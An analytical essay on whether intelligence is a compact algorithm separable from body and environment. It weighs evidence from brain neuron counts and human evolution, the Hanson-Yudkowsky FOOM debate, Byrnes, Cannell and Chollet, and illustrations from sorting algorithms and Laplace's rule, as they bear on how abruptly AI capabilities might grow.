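Elephants are an obvious problem for the view that adding neurons adds intelligence. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, about three times the human figure, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The elephant's cortex had only 5.6 billion, against about 16 billion in a human's. A defender can reply that only neurons in the cortex matter, but this concedes to the algorithm view that it matters where the extra tissue goes.

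*The uniqueness of the human brain* cites three studies of neurons in the human cortex, in each of which the counts varied by 100% or more between individuals. Some of that variation is probably measurement error. But if some people really have half as many cortical neurons as others, the number alone can't explain the gap between humans and chimpanzees, because nobody has found ordinary adults with abilities midway between the two.

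Still, the extra tissue may have been easy to produce. According to *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*, small changes in gene regulation that prolong growth before birth may help explain the large human brain. The cells that later produce neurons first multiply by dividing in two. If every cell divides each time, one extra round doubles their number and two quadruple it, so tripling it takes fewer than two extra rounds. That would be the kind of physically simple change that the small-change claim describes.

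The human brain took millions of years to reach its present size, although selection can change the size of an organ quickly, as it did with the guppies' brains. Yudkowsky therefore argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that if a scaled-up *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human, humans would probably have evolved much sooner. He concludes that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is almost certainly in the brain's algorithms. But lack of food or the danger of childbirth might also have slowed brain growth, so the slow growth is only moderate evidence for better algorithms.

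### Better organisation that made extra tissue pay

On this second explanation, a brain gets more out of each extra neuron because it is better organised. This predicts that a small brain could do more than an ape's if organised differently. *Homo floresiensis* may be an example, because it made sophisticated stone tools with a brain hardly larger than a chimpanzee's. Its brain was small for *Homo*, so its ancestors may have lost brain volume while keeping a useful organisation. But fossils can't confirm this, and the species may also have been better than apes at passing on skills.

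Yudkowsky uses the growth of the brain itself to argue that extra thinking kept paying off. His reasoning goes as follows:

1. An animal has a limited amount of energy to divide between its organs. If a little more energy for the immune system would lead to more surviving offspring than the same energy for the brain, selection will favour animals that shift energy to the immune system. Over time, the last unit of energy should bring about the same benefit in either place.
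2. Suppose a mutation makes the brain more efficient, so that it does the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%.
3. The species could now keep the saving and have a smaller brain. This is what one would expect if more thinking hardly helped animals reproduce, or if more neurons hardly improved their thinking.
4. Over most of the history of human ancestors, brains became larger and used more energy.
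5. So extra neurons must have produced significantly more thinking, and extra thinking must have produced significantly more offspring. Improvements in the brain's algorithms had raised the return on brain tissue.

Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. If lighting becomes cheaper, people may light so many more rooms that they spend more on lighting overall. Someone whose rooms are already bright enough will save the money, as in the third step.

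The argument is weak where it infers better algorithms from larger brains. If early humans found richer food, they would have had more energy for every organ and could have supported a larger brain without any improvement in its design. Competition with other clever humans could also have made thinking more useful. In both cases, the half of the conclusion that says extra neurons were worth having would still hold, but the growth would not be evidence of improved organisation.

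Yudkowsky says we can also learn very little from the inference about how much intelligence a brain of fixed design would gain by becoming larger. It does count against one pessimistic model, in which every equal step in ability requires ten times as much hardware. Under that model, a brain 3.3 times as large would gain only about half a step, and the difference between chimpanzees and humans looks larger than that. But the model might still be true of a fixed design, since the organisation of the brain probably changed as well.

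By the same reasoning, the recent shrinkage may mean that the returns on brain tissue have fallen. Yudkowsky allows for this in a footnote, saying that recent gains in efficiency may have reduced the total resources the brain uses. People did not necessarily become less intelligent, but the benefits of a larger brain for survival and reproduction apparently no longer outweighed the extra energy it used. Most of what now separates humans from chimpanzees, from farming to spacecraft, came after this change.

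### Learning from other people

This timing fits the third explanation, that humans are mainly better at learning from one another. If so, people without access to others' knowledge would not be very impressive, and a group's abilities could grow for thousands of years while its members' brains stayed the same.

In the best-known comparison of young children with apes, *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half, who were too young for reading or school. Some tests covered the physical world, such as keeping track of objects and quantities, and others covered the social world, such as learning from a demonstration. The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right on the physical tests. On the social tests, the children were more than twice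 as successful as the apes, according to Scientific American. In one social test, which required getting food out of a tube, the children copied the experimenter and soon succeeded, whereas the apes mostly bit and scratched the tube.

The researchers concluded that humans have special social skills rather than just more general intelligence. That is plausible for toddlers, but the equal physical scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) reports that the team deliberately chose an age at which children's physical skills are about the same as chimpanzees'. A child of two and a half still has many years of brain development ahead. The result shows that children surpass apes in social skills first, but not that their later gains in physical reasoning all come from culture. The demonstrator was also human, which may have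 made the social tests easier for the children.

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about AI, combines this explanation with the first. He argues that humans have a standard primate brain, somewhat enlarged and trained for longer, and that without culture they would not be much smarter than apes. The large jump came when language let people share what they learned. He thinks this could happen only once and that AI systems trained on human text have already inherited the results, so he does not expect a second jump of the same kind from them.

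Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that progress sped up enormously once human ancestors could pass on knowledge as well as genes. Before then, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died, and natural selection passed on only a slight genetic change each generation. AI developers have never had this limitation, since they can keep a model's training data and code when they build the next one.

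Yudkowsky takes the possibility of a one-time gain seriously. He accepts that no single brain discovered electricity, and that some credit for the Moon landing belongs to writing and large populations. But he does not think culture and individual ability can be separated neatly. He expects that chimpanzees would not understand linear algebra in a million years, even if scientists could transfer skills directly from one chimpanzee to another.

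He also doubts that humans have exhausted the gains from communication. People have to explain what they know in words, whereas an AI system could copy a complete skill to thousands of others. In that sense, humans may be only 1% past the threshold. The first 1% may have brought most of the benefit, but the printing press made knowledge easier to share long after people could write, and the Industrial Revolution followed. Cannell is probably right that AI systems won't repeat the transition humans made, but they might still gain a lot from sharing knowledge better than people do.

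### What evolution was selecting for

Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes a different objection from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, which would apply even if human brains were in themselves much better than chimpanzees'. Natural selection was not favouring chimpanzees that were good at science, technology or accumulating culture, so it is unsurprising that some fairly simple change could make them much better at these things. Selection improves the traits that help an individual reproduce, and other abilities may suddenly improve as a side effect. AI developers, by contrast, look for useful abilities all the time, so they should find such improvements early and in small steps. The human case is therefore little evidence of how abruptly AI will improve.

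Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, illustrated this point with an example in the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. If a physicist takes up abstract algebra and learns it unusually fast because of her years of related mathematics, a graph of her ability in algebra will show a sudden jump. That jump would not show that ability in algebra always comes in jumps, because she had not been trying to learn it before.

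Ngo replied that culture might be of little use to an animal until its other skills are good enough, so evolution may not have missed an easy opportunity. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts for about ten learners on average. With a 95% chance, it lasts for about twenty, so a small improvement in copying can double how long knowledge survives. If AI abilities also depend on one another in this way, they could improve suddenly even if developers are looking for them. Ngo very roughly estimated a 40% chance that this explanation is the main reason other species lack advanced culture, a 45% chance that the main reason is a lack of selection for culture, and a 15% chance that it is the complexity of the skills.

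Ngo also doubted that developers would do as well as Christiano expects. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after the book *Perceptrons* cast doubt on them, and they might overlook another simple improvement while computing power keeps growing. The gain could then be large when someone noticed it. He thought it only 30% likely that people would continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems.

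Shah answered that Christiano's argument does not require developers to be clever, only to select AI systems for usefulness, which evolution never did with apes. This seems right, and it weakens the comparison considerably. But selecting for the right goal does not ensure gradual progress if the abilities it requires are useless until several are in place. Nobody can test what would happen if someone bred monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation, but Shah expected much steadier progress than in human evolution, while Ngo leaned slightly towards a similar jump.

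Yudkowsky's answer to Christiano is about what is possible, not how soon engineers will find it. Whatever traits selection favoured, it turned an ape into a human without adding many genes, and a brain that evolved for making hand axes and outwitting rivals could later build nuclear reactors. So relatively few changes must be able to extend a mind's abilities very widely. This is compatible with Christiano's objection. He expects that simple changes could greatly improve a chimpanzee's abilities, and questions only whether AI would go through a similar jump.

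### What changed besides the brain

The human case would be much better evidence for the small-change claim if only the brain had changed. Human ancestors were already adapted to walking long distances when their brains were still small, as *A synthesis of the theories and concepts of early human evolution* describes for *Australopithecus afarensis*. Stone tools gave them access to better food well before the largest increases in brain size.

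A human brain uses more than three times as much energy as a chimpanzee-sized brain would, assuming the same energy use per millilitre. The extra energy has to come from more food, better food or lower energy use elsewhere in the body. Pregnancy and childhood also became longer, which gave the brain more time to grow and children more time to learn. Language is useless without someone to talk to, so any improvement in it depended on the group as well as the speaker.

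Tattersall and his colleagues argue that it makes little sense to trace the evolution of the brain apart from the species it belonged to, since whole organisms survive or die. This is a problem for the claim that intelligence is separable from the organism, because no human ancestor got a better brain while its body and surroundings stayed the same.

Chimpanzees and humans have very similar genomes, and their brain tissue follows the same scaling rules, yet their abilities differ vastly. This is good evidence that a large difference in ability does not require an equally large difference in genes or brain tissue. But the changes that produced it were not necessarily simple. Even a 1% difference between two genomes of three billion letters means 30 million differences, though most of them probably have no effect, and the seven million years since the two lineages split amount to about 280,000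 human generations.

If one of these changes removed a bottleneck, it may have worked only because others had already happened. A chimpanzee with three times as many neurons would still have a chimpanzee's diet and childhood, and only other chimpanzees to learn from. We can't tell from the fossil record how much smarter it would be.

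## What it means to call intelligence an algorithm

Neither the altered mice nor the fossils of early humans settle how much smarter a simple change could make an animal. A supporter of the algorithm view might reply that the question needs no experiment, because the idea of adding intelligence to something is confused from the start. The argument goes like this:

1. Intelligence is a procedure.
2. A procedure consists in how the parts of a system work together.
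3. So nobody can make a system more intelligent by adding something to it without changing how the system works.

Both premises are nearly right, but the conclusion is much less of an obstacle than it sounds.

### Testing the argument

Under Legg and Hutter's definition, intelligence is more like a score than a procedure, and very different procedures can get similar scores. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering events towards a goal. The stock market predicts share prices better than almost any individual, and the chess program Stockfish steers games towards checkmate, yet neither works much like a brain. The premise should therefore be that a system's intelligence depends on its procedure.

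It also depends on the machine, since a faster computer lets the same chess program look further ahead. So if "how the system works" means the procedure, the conclusion is false in cases like this one.

The premise about parts working together fits living things well. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, compares the components of a mind to the heart. The heart has no particular task in the outside world, such as running down prey, but it supplies oxygen to everything else, so without it the whole body stops working. For algorithms in general, the premise is a little too strong, because the steps matter more than the parts that carry them out.

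An algorithm can also be something that only a whole system carries out. Hillis (1988) wrote that the emergent intelligence he could most easily imagine would be a system in which symbolic, rule-following thought was a property of the whole. Intelligence can therefore be both an algorithm and a system-level property.

The main problem is that "changing how the system works" is ambiguous. In a weak sense, anything that affects a system does this, as when oil loosens a hinge or fertiliser changes a plant's chemistry. The conclusion is then true but rules out nothing. In a strong sense, the phrase means redesigning most of the system. That would be a serious obstacle, but it doesn't follow from the premises, since an engineer can sometimes transform a procedure by rewriting a small part of it.

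### Sorting a million items

Sorting is a useful test because everybody agrees that it is a procedure. Suppose a computer has to put a million names in alphabetical order. A simple method is to go through the list to find the name that comes first, set it aside, go through the rest to find the next one, and so on. Finding the first name takes 999,999 comparisons, and the second takes 999,998. The total is 1,000,000 × 999,999 ÷ 2, or about 500 billion comparisons.

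A better method, called merge sort, begins by treating each name as a sorted list of one. It merges these lists in pairs and repeats the process with the resulting lists until only one is left. Merging two sorted lists is quick because the next name is always at the front of one of them, so one comparison is enough to place it. Each round takes at most a million comparisons. Twenty rounds are enough, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, so the whole sort takes at most 20 million comparisons. At 100 million comparisons a second, the simple method takes about 83 minutes and merge sort takes a fifth of a second.

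No part of the computer accounts for this gain, since the processor, memory and power supply are the same as before. The gain also grows with the length of the list. The better method hardly matters with ten names, where the simple method needs 45 comparisons and merge sort needs up to 25. With a million names, the simple method needs 25,000 times as many comparisons as merge sort, and with ten million it needs more than 200,000 times as many. Someone who bought faster computers but kept the simple method would fall further behind as the lists grew.

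So far the example supports the algorithm view. But a merge sort program is only a few dozen lines long, and anyone can copy it to another computer. That computer needs only a compatible processor and some spare memory, because the usual version keeps a second copy of the list while it works. Within sorting, replacing the program therefore satisfies the small-change claim, the separability claim and a limited version of the portability claim. An improvement can come entirely from better organisation and still be easy to copy between machines.

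The sorting example also shows that improvements to an algorithm can run out. Computer scientists have proved that any method of sorting by comparing names needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons for some lists of a million names. Merge sort is within a few per cent of that limit, so after one change that brought a 25,000-fold gain, the number of comparisons could hardly fall further. Nobody has a similar proof for intelligence, so nobody knows how much room for improvement is left.

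### Changing the program in an organism and in a computer

What an octopus's neurons do depends on where they grew, what they connect to and how strong each connection is. Its program isn't stored in a separate file, so changing the program means changing the tissue. Piekniewski (2023), in *The Atom of Intelligence*, draws a similar contrast between control in software and in living things. In software, a controller's gain (how strongly it responds to an error) is an abstract number that takes no resources to use and can grow without limit. In an organism, a chemical or electrical mechanism has to produce the response, and that mechanism uses resources and has its own behaviour.

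Living things also have many layers that depend on one another. Scientific American describes how cells with their own local goals build and repair organs, and how organs belong to a body that preserves itself. A change at the bottom can disrupt everything above it, and Yudkowsky gives the genetic code as an example. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters. There are 64 such groups but only 20 amino acids, so several groups can stand for the same amino acid. Reassigning one of these spare groups to a new amino acid would let cells build new kinds of protein, but it would also garble every existing gene that uses the group, unless millions of other changes happened at the same moment.

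Evolution can't coordinate changes like that, but engineers sometimes can. In 2019, Jason Chin's laboratory in Cambridge replaced more than 18,000 three-letter groups in a bacterium's DNA by synthesising a whole new genome. So something "built into tissue" can be changed, though with difficulty. People also acquire procedures without surgery. A child who learns long division has a new algorithm in her brain, but learning it takes months of practice, and her brother will need to practise for months too.

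An ordinary computer stores its program in memory, separate from the processor, and a technician can overwrite it in seconds with a tiny physical change. If intelligence is an algorithm, it is therefore hard to add to an organism but may be easy to add to a computer.

How easy it is to change an AI system's program depends on what counts as the program, because a modern system has two layers. One is the code that tells a neural network how to learn, which can be short. The other is the network's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and most of what the system can do depends on them. Copying finished weights to another computer is quick. But a better learning method usually makes the old weights useless, so after even a small change to the code, the developer may have to train a new model, which can take months.

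Combining two sets of weights is harder than copying one. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected AI systems to have great difficulty exchanging knowledge. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of his debate with Robin Hanson, argues that this has turned out to be fairly easy. If two networks come from the same original model, a developer can often blend their abilities by averaging their weights. A commenter objected that this works only for networks with the same starting point and the same early training, which excludes most pairs of language models. Averaging two unrelated networks would probably produce a useless one. As with the human glia in mouse brains, the combination works only because the receiving system already has nearly the right organisation.

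The objection to adding intelligence can therefore be correct even if a fast takeoff is possible. Yudkowsky's 2002 paper, for example, rejects any "single essence of intelligence" and treats the mind as an intricate system of interdependent parts, but it also predicts AI systems that improve their own design. He wrote, however, that self-improvement would be a consequence of having a fairly intelligent system and "not a cheap way to achieve AI".

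### Many tools or a few insights

If intelligence is an algorithm, that algorithm could be compact or sprawling. If it is compact, like merge sort, a short set of principles accounts for most of intelligence, and a system that follows them can learn the rest. If it is sprawling, like a country's tax law, which is also roughly an algorithm, intelligence consists of many separate methods and a large store of knowledge, with no short description.

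Hanson defends the sprawling version in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, where he says that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. He says academics like to reduce their subjects to simple essences, but living things and industrial economies improve through many small things, and he expects the same of intelligence. He reads the research on human uniqueness the same way, and thinks language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain, not from a clearly different architecture (the overall plan of how the parts fit together).

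Hanson's main historical example is the engineer Douglas Engelbart, whom he discusses in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the book of their 2008 exchanges. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that a team could use computers to build better tools, use those tools to build better ones still, and so on. He understood the possibilities long before almost anyone else, and in 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, video conferencing and a forerunner of the web. But by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team broke up. Hanson doubts that a visit to the future would have helped Engelbart much. He argues that besides a few key insights, most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who make and use the tools.

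Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights into architecture to matter most. He thought Engelbart's case differed from the rise of human brains in how quickly the results of one improvement feed into the next. This reply explains why Engelbart's loop was slow, since a better mouse does very little to improve the brain that has to design the next mouse. But it doesn't show that a few insights would be enough to make an AI's loop fast.

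Hanson and Yudkowsky did agree on why the question matters for takeoff. Hanson listed conditions under which one competitor can get far ahead of the rest, including "lumpy design", in which quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list. If the algorithm is compact, one laboratory might find the crucial part and get far ahead of the others. If it is made up of many small parts, each laboratory will have some of them, and no single discovery will give anyone a large lead.

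They also drew opposite lessons from the same program. In the 1970s and 1980s the AI researcher Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, which solved problems with rules of thumb and could modify those rules. Yudkowsky admired the design and complained that hardly anyone had reused it. Lenat decided that architecture mattered less than knowledge, and that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little. He therefore started Cyc, a project to type common knowledge into a computer by hand, in statements such as one that connects Bob to engineering by the relation "works as". According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Cyc's makers now claim 25 million such statements. In 2008 Hanson thought the approach reasonable, and suggested that anyone who admired Eurisko should take its inventor's conclusion seriously.

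Yudkowsky had already criticised this kind of project in 2002 with an analogy. He described researchers who don't know how addition works and try to build a calculator by listing facts, such as that twenty-one plus sixteen is thirty-seven. For numbers of 32 binary digits, the list would need about 18 billion billion entries (2⁶⁴). The researchers might conclude that addition requires an enormous amount of common sense, when they only lack a short procedure for adding digits and carrying. He admitted that the analogy was somewhat unfair, because it doesn't show that the same mistake caused the troubles of real AI projects. There may be no such short procedure for knowing which foods go off in the sun.

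By 2011 Hanson had conceded that Cyc still didn't learn fast, and that it might have too little content, the wrong content or the wrong format. Typing in knowledge by hand now looks like a dead end. But he was right that AI systems would need a huge amount of content, which language models get by training on trillions of words. Yudkowsky was right that a general method of learning would beat a catalogue of facts, but he badly underestimated how much computing power would contribute. The review of their debate concludes that Hanson probably predicted a little better overall, though several readers thought Yudkowsky had.

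The disagreement persists partly because "the algorithm" can refer to either a language model's learning code or the trained model. A programmer can write a working version of the learning code in several hundred lines. That code produces a set of weights that may run to hundreds of billions of numbers, and nobody has found a short description of them. Whether someone calls intelligence compact therefore depends on which of the two they mean.

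### A mind in layers

Yudkowsky's 2002 paper doesn't fit either version neatly. He accused AI researchers of "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence the way a few equations explain much of physics. In his view, researchers kept picking one feature of the brain, such as parallel processing or logic, and building a system with only that feature. On that point he was closer to Hanson's view than to the one he defended against Hanson six years later.

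But in Yudkowsky's account, the parts of a mind specialise in internal functions, and most abilities need most of the parts, whereas removing one of Hanson's tools from a workshop makes only one kind of job harder. Yudkowsky arranged the parts in five levels. From lowest to highest, they are neurons (or code, in a machine), the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

Yudkowsky illustrated the levels by asking readers to picture a triangular light bulb, which most people can do in under a second. They have to pick out the triangle's shape rather than its colour or the width of its lines, turn a flat figure into a solid one, and fit it to what they know about bulbs. Yudkowsky noticed that he had also rounded off the edges, apparently because sharp glass is dangerous. A program that stores "triangular" and "light bulb" as two labels can do none of this, however many other labels it links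 them to. He was right to offer the exercise only as an illustration, not as evidence, because people are poor at reporting how their own minds work.

In the paper, Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would have to design the levels themselves, and he ridiculed the claim that early neural networks worked like human brains. Developers of language models instead trained a fairly uniform network, without writing separate modules for concepts or deliberation, and any division of labour within it developed during training. This is evidence against his method for building a mind, but much weaker evidence against his description of a finished one, since a trained network may well have interdependent levels that no one planned.

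### The case for a compact learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argued for the compact version in 2025. He believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models don't have it. His main evidence is the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He takes the whole cortex to be more or less one algorithm that learns from scratch. Humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets with the same brain design.

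Byrnes adds that the design has to fit in the genome. Each of the three billion letters in human DNA carries two bits of information, for a total of 750 megabytes. A brain has around 100 trillion connections, so there is only one bit of DNA for every 17,000 of them. Genes can't list the connections one by one, so they have to supply general rules for growth and learning, and experience determines the remaining details of the wiring.

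The genome's size rules out an inborn catalogue of everything an adult knows, but it doesn't show that the inborn part is simple. At 50 characters a line, 750 megabytes would be 15 million lines of code. Only some of the genome concerns the brain, but even a small fraction would have room for thousands of specialised tools. One reader pointed out that Byrnes supports the idea of a core simpler than a language model by citing an organ that looks much messier than one. Another suspected that part of the recipe is outside the genome, in the cellular machinery that reads it.

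Byrnes guesses that a brain-like AI could run at human level, and even learn from scratch, on about one gaming graphics card. Once such a system did anything impressive, he thinks 30 person-years of further research or less might make it far better than people at nearly everything. He guesses this would take at most two years, and possibly almost no time, even without a loop of self-improvement. He also assumes that language models will never reach that level by themselves, which he did not try to prove and most researchers in his field do not accept.

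Someone can believe the compact version without expecting any of this. Jacob Cannell, the engineer who doubts that AI will repeat the jump from apes to humans, argued in 2015 that the brain is a universal learning machine. *A Decade Later* (2025), a post by his company Vast, summarizes his thesis as the claim that the brain is a general-purpose learning system rather than a patchwork of genetically programmed modules. It also says that progress in AI has confirmed this, though Vast is not a neutral source on its founder's work. Cannell and Byrnes largely agree about the cortex, but they disagree about whether today's AI already has a learning algorithm about as good as the cortex's, in which case there may be no large improvement left to find.

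### What would count as evidence

Brain damage can show whether a part of the brain serves one purpose or many. An apparently specialised patch of cortex near the bottom of the brain helps people recognise faces. Yudkowsky cites a suggestion by the psychologist Susan Carey that people who lose this ability also tend to lose other fine visual expertise. Hanson's picture of separate tools would be less plausible if that pattern were general, and more plausible if damage regularly removed one skill and spared everything else.

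Rewiring is a more direct test of whether the cortex is uniform. In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur reported on ferrets in which surgeons had redirected nerves from the eye into the hearing pathway soon after birth. The ferrets treated signals arriving by that route as sight. Cortex that normally handles sound had learned to handle images, as the compact version predicts. But the ferrets saw less sharply through it than through ordinary visual cortex, so the areas are probably not fully interchangeable.

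Byrnes also points to deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy and created their own. He thinks this shows that brains don't depend on imitation the way language models do. A reader replied by citing a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, in which simulated agents that began without language developed signals with recognisable meanings because they had to cooperate. The experiment weakens the contrast, although the agents' signals were far simpler than a human language.

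Comparisons of how much data people and machines need are easy to misuse as evidence about their algorithms. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, whereas developers train self-driving systems on billions of miles. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* attributes to Byrnes the conclusion that much better algorithms must remain to be discovered. Byrnes answered that he had not argued this, and that the comparison is unfair because the teenager also brings years of other experience. A fair comparison would count everything both learners had seen and whatever evolution had built into the teenager.

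People disagree about what the history of AI shows, though it should be the most helpful evidence. In the discussion of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, one side noted that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, credited GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3 to a hundred little things. A commenter on the other side replied that the transformer, the network design behind both models, is a simple idea, and that most of the rest was computing power and engineering. This commenter expected someone to match GPT-4 with very simple code within two or three years, since the first system to reach a new level is often full of clumsy tricks that later ones can drop. Meta's Llama 3.1 came close to this in 2024, when it reached roughly GPT-4's level with a fairly standard transformer. But only the code was simple, since reaching that level took training on about 15 trillion fragments of words.

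Researchers have also built several alternatives to the transformer, which perform about as well but do not clearly beat it. One of Byrnes's readers inferred that the choice of design no longer matters much and that most gains come from scale. Another replied that all these designs might share a weakness of the general approach. A new design that learned as much from a thousandth of the data and computing power would settle that point in Byrnes's favour. If every new design performed about as well as the others for years more, the hidden core he proposes would become less likely, though this could never quite rule it out.

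## Whether intelligence can be separated from body and surroundings

Even a compact learning algorithm would have to learn through some body and in some surroundings. In *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), François Chollet argued that this dependence rules out an intelligence explosion. He objects to the idea of a "brain in jar" that could become ever more intelligent whatever its situation. In his view, a mind works only together with its body, upbringing, environment and the problems it has to solve, so improving the brain alone can't achieve much. This argument counts against the separability claim, and his best-known example, a human brain in an octopus, also counts against portability.

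In his reply to Chollet's essay, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky wrote that he knew of no major technical writer, himself and Bostrom included, who claimed that a mind could solve problems independently of its environment. So he and Chollet both accept that a mind needs a body or surroundings of some kind, but they disagree about how closely it is tied to a particular body or environment.

### Chollet's examples and Yudkowsky's replies

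Chollet asks what would happen to a newly created human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the ocean. He doubts that it would learn to use eight limbs, or even survive more than a few days. A human brain has built-in expectations of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a moving head, and he thinks it needs these expectations to begin controlling a body.

Yudkowsky calls it an empirical question whether the part of the human brain that controls movement would be unable to learn an octopus-like body or would only learn it slowly. Either way, he expects that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot with their full powers of learning, as they learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes. He also imagines a program, "MotorCortex Zero", that would practise on randomly generated bodies for three days and could then quickly learn any body of that class.

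The console is a weaker example than it looks, because the person using it still has human hands and eyes, and an engineer has designed the controls to suit them. People can clearly operate strange machines through their own bodies, but the portability claim requires more than that. MotorCortex Zero would be a much better test, and roboticists have since built something like it.

Chollet also says that children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence and can't acquire language later, though he admits that the evidence is scarce. Yudkowsky compares this with eyesight. The visual part of the brain develops badly without light, but that doesn't mean light contains the instructions for seeing. Because every child received light, natural selection didn't favor brains that could develop without it. If one child in ten had grown up in total darkness, he argues, humans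 would very probably have evolved another way to prepare the brain for vision. Likewise, children's need for culture doesn't show how much of their intelligence comes from it.

He also gives the example of AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go that started from a large collection of human games. Less than two years later, its successor AlphaGo Zero learned the game in three days by playing against itself, and became far better than any human without needing the Go culture that people had built up over centuries.

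However, AlphaGo Zero had a perfect substitute for the outside world. The rules of Go are short and exact, so a computer can play millions of games and determine who won each one. A program that has to learn how wet cloth folds, or what customers will buy, needs contact with cloth or customers, or a very good simulation of them. The example shows that a machine can do without culture in a field that a computer can simulate exactly, but other fields may be different.

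From these cases Chollet concludes that tuning its brain cannot make an agent arbitrarily more intelligent, just as speeding up the conveyor belt cannot make a factory produce more. But whether a faster belt helps depends on the factory. Suppose the paint shop needs ten minutes per car. If the belt delivers a car every five minutes, the factory makes six cars an hour, and a faster belt changes nothing. If the belt delivers a car every twenty minutes, the factory makes three an hour, and doubling the belt's speed doubles production, after which the paint shop is the limit. So Chollet is right that improving one part will eventually stop helping, but it may help a great deal before then.

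His last example is people with extremely high IQs. He argues that if the brain determined what someone could achieve, they would solve problems thought unsolvable and take over the world. Scott Aaronson answered by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. Yudkowsky answers that even they differed very little from everyone else. None of them had a brain a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than normal, and because sexual reproduction breaks up sets of genes, none could have had much mental machinery that other people lack. He compares inferring the limits of machines from the cleverest human to inferring that no human can walk on the Moon because the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets.

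This removes Chollet's upper limit, but it isn't evidence that a much better brain would bring much more power. The two writers also consider different cases. Chollet says that a superhuman AI in a human body would probably do no better than a smart person today. Yudkowsky asks whether it couldn't absorb the internet, beat the stock market or work out how proteins fold. Absorbing the internet takes a fast connection to computers, which a human body doesn't have, so he has changed the AI's surroundings as well as its brain. This is fair in a debate about AI, since real AI systems already run on computers with such connections, but it means that part of the AI's power in his example comes from its surroundings.

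### The no-free-lunch theorem

Chollet also argues from the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. He infers that general intelligence doesn't exist, and that an algorithm can be intelligent only with respect to a specific problem.

A small case shows why the theorem is true. Suppose a program is given the results of two coin flips and has to guess the third. There are eight possible sequences of three flips. Whatever the first two flips were, the third is heads in one sequence and tails in another, so any guess is right in one and wrong in the other. Every program therefore scores four out of eight, whether it looks for patterns or always guesses tails. Longer sequences give the same result.

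The argument depends on giving all eight sequences equal weight. On that assumption, a coin that has landed heads a thousand times in a row is as likely to land tails next as heads, because each continuation is a single sequence. Nobody expects the real world to behave like that. A reader remarked in a forum discussion of Chollet's essay, *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, that superintelligent machines would be helpless in a completely random universe, but that people worry about machines that outperform humans in this one.

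Yudkowsky's example of generality is that people could function on the Moon, although evolution had not prepared them for it, because the same regularities hold there as on Earth. Octopuses have never gone there. The example could also partly support Chollet, since the astronauts brought their own air and relied on hundreds of thousands of people at home. But the theorem doesn't explain why humans could organise that help and octopuses couldn't.

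### Predictors that master more and more environments

To show what generality can mean without beating chance on all possible problems, Yudkowsky uses Laplace's rule of succession. The rule predicts the next flip of a coin that may be biased to any degree. It starts from the assumption that every degree of bias is equally likely. After M heads and N tails, the probability that the next flip is heads is:

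(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Before any flips, this gives 1/2. After four heads and no tails it gives 5/6, so tails is still possible. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, or about 0.67.

Laplace's rule can learn about many kinds of coin, though nobody designed it for any one of them. Suppose another predictor always gives heads a probability of 0.73. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, nothing can beat this predictor, but Laplace's rule will be close behind. After 200 flips with 146 heads, it gives 147/202, or 0.728. If the coin lands heads only 7% of the time, the fixed predictor never corrects its error, while Laplace's rule gives 15/202, or 0.074, after 200 flips with 14 heads.

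Laplace's rule has limits too, because it ignores the order of the flips. If they repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails, it settles on a 1/3 probability of heads for every flip, whereas a person soon notices the pattern and becomes nearly certain of each result. Solomonoff induction is more general. It considers every computer program that could have produced the flips so far and combines their predictions, giving shorter programs more weight, as Legg and Hutter do with environments. It can learn any sequence that a short enough program generates. No real computer can carry it out, so it serves as an ideal for comparison.

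| Predictor | Coin with 73% heads | Coin with another fixed bias | Simple repeating pattern | Any sequence from a short program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.73 | At once | Never | Never | Never |
| Laplace's rule | After some flips | After some flips | Never | Rarely |
| A person | After some flips | After some flips | Usually | Sometimes |
| Solomonoff induction | After some flips | After some flips | After some flips | After some flips |

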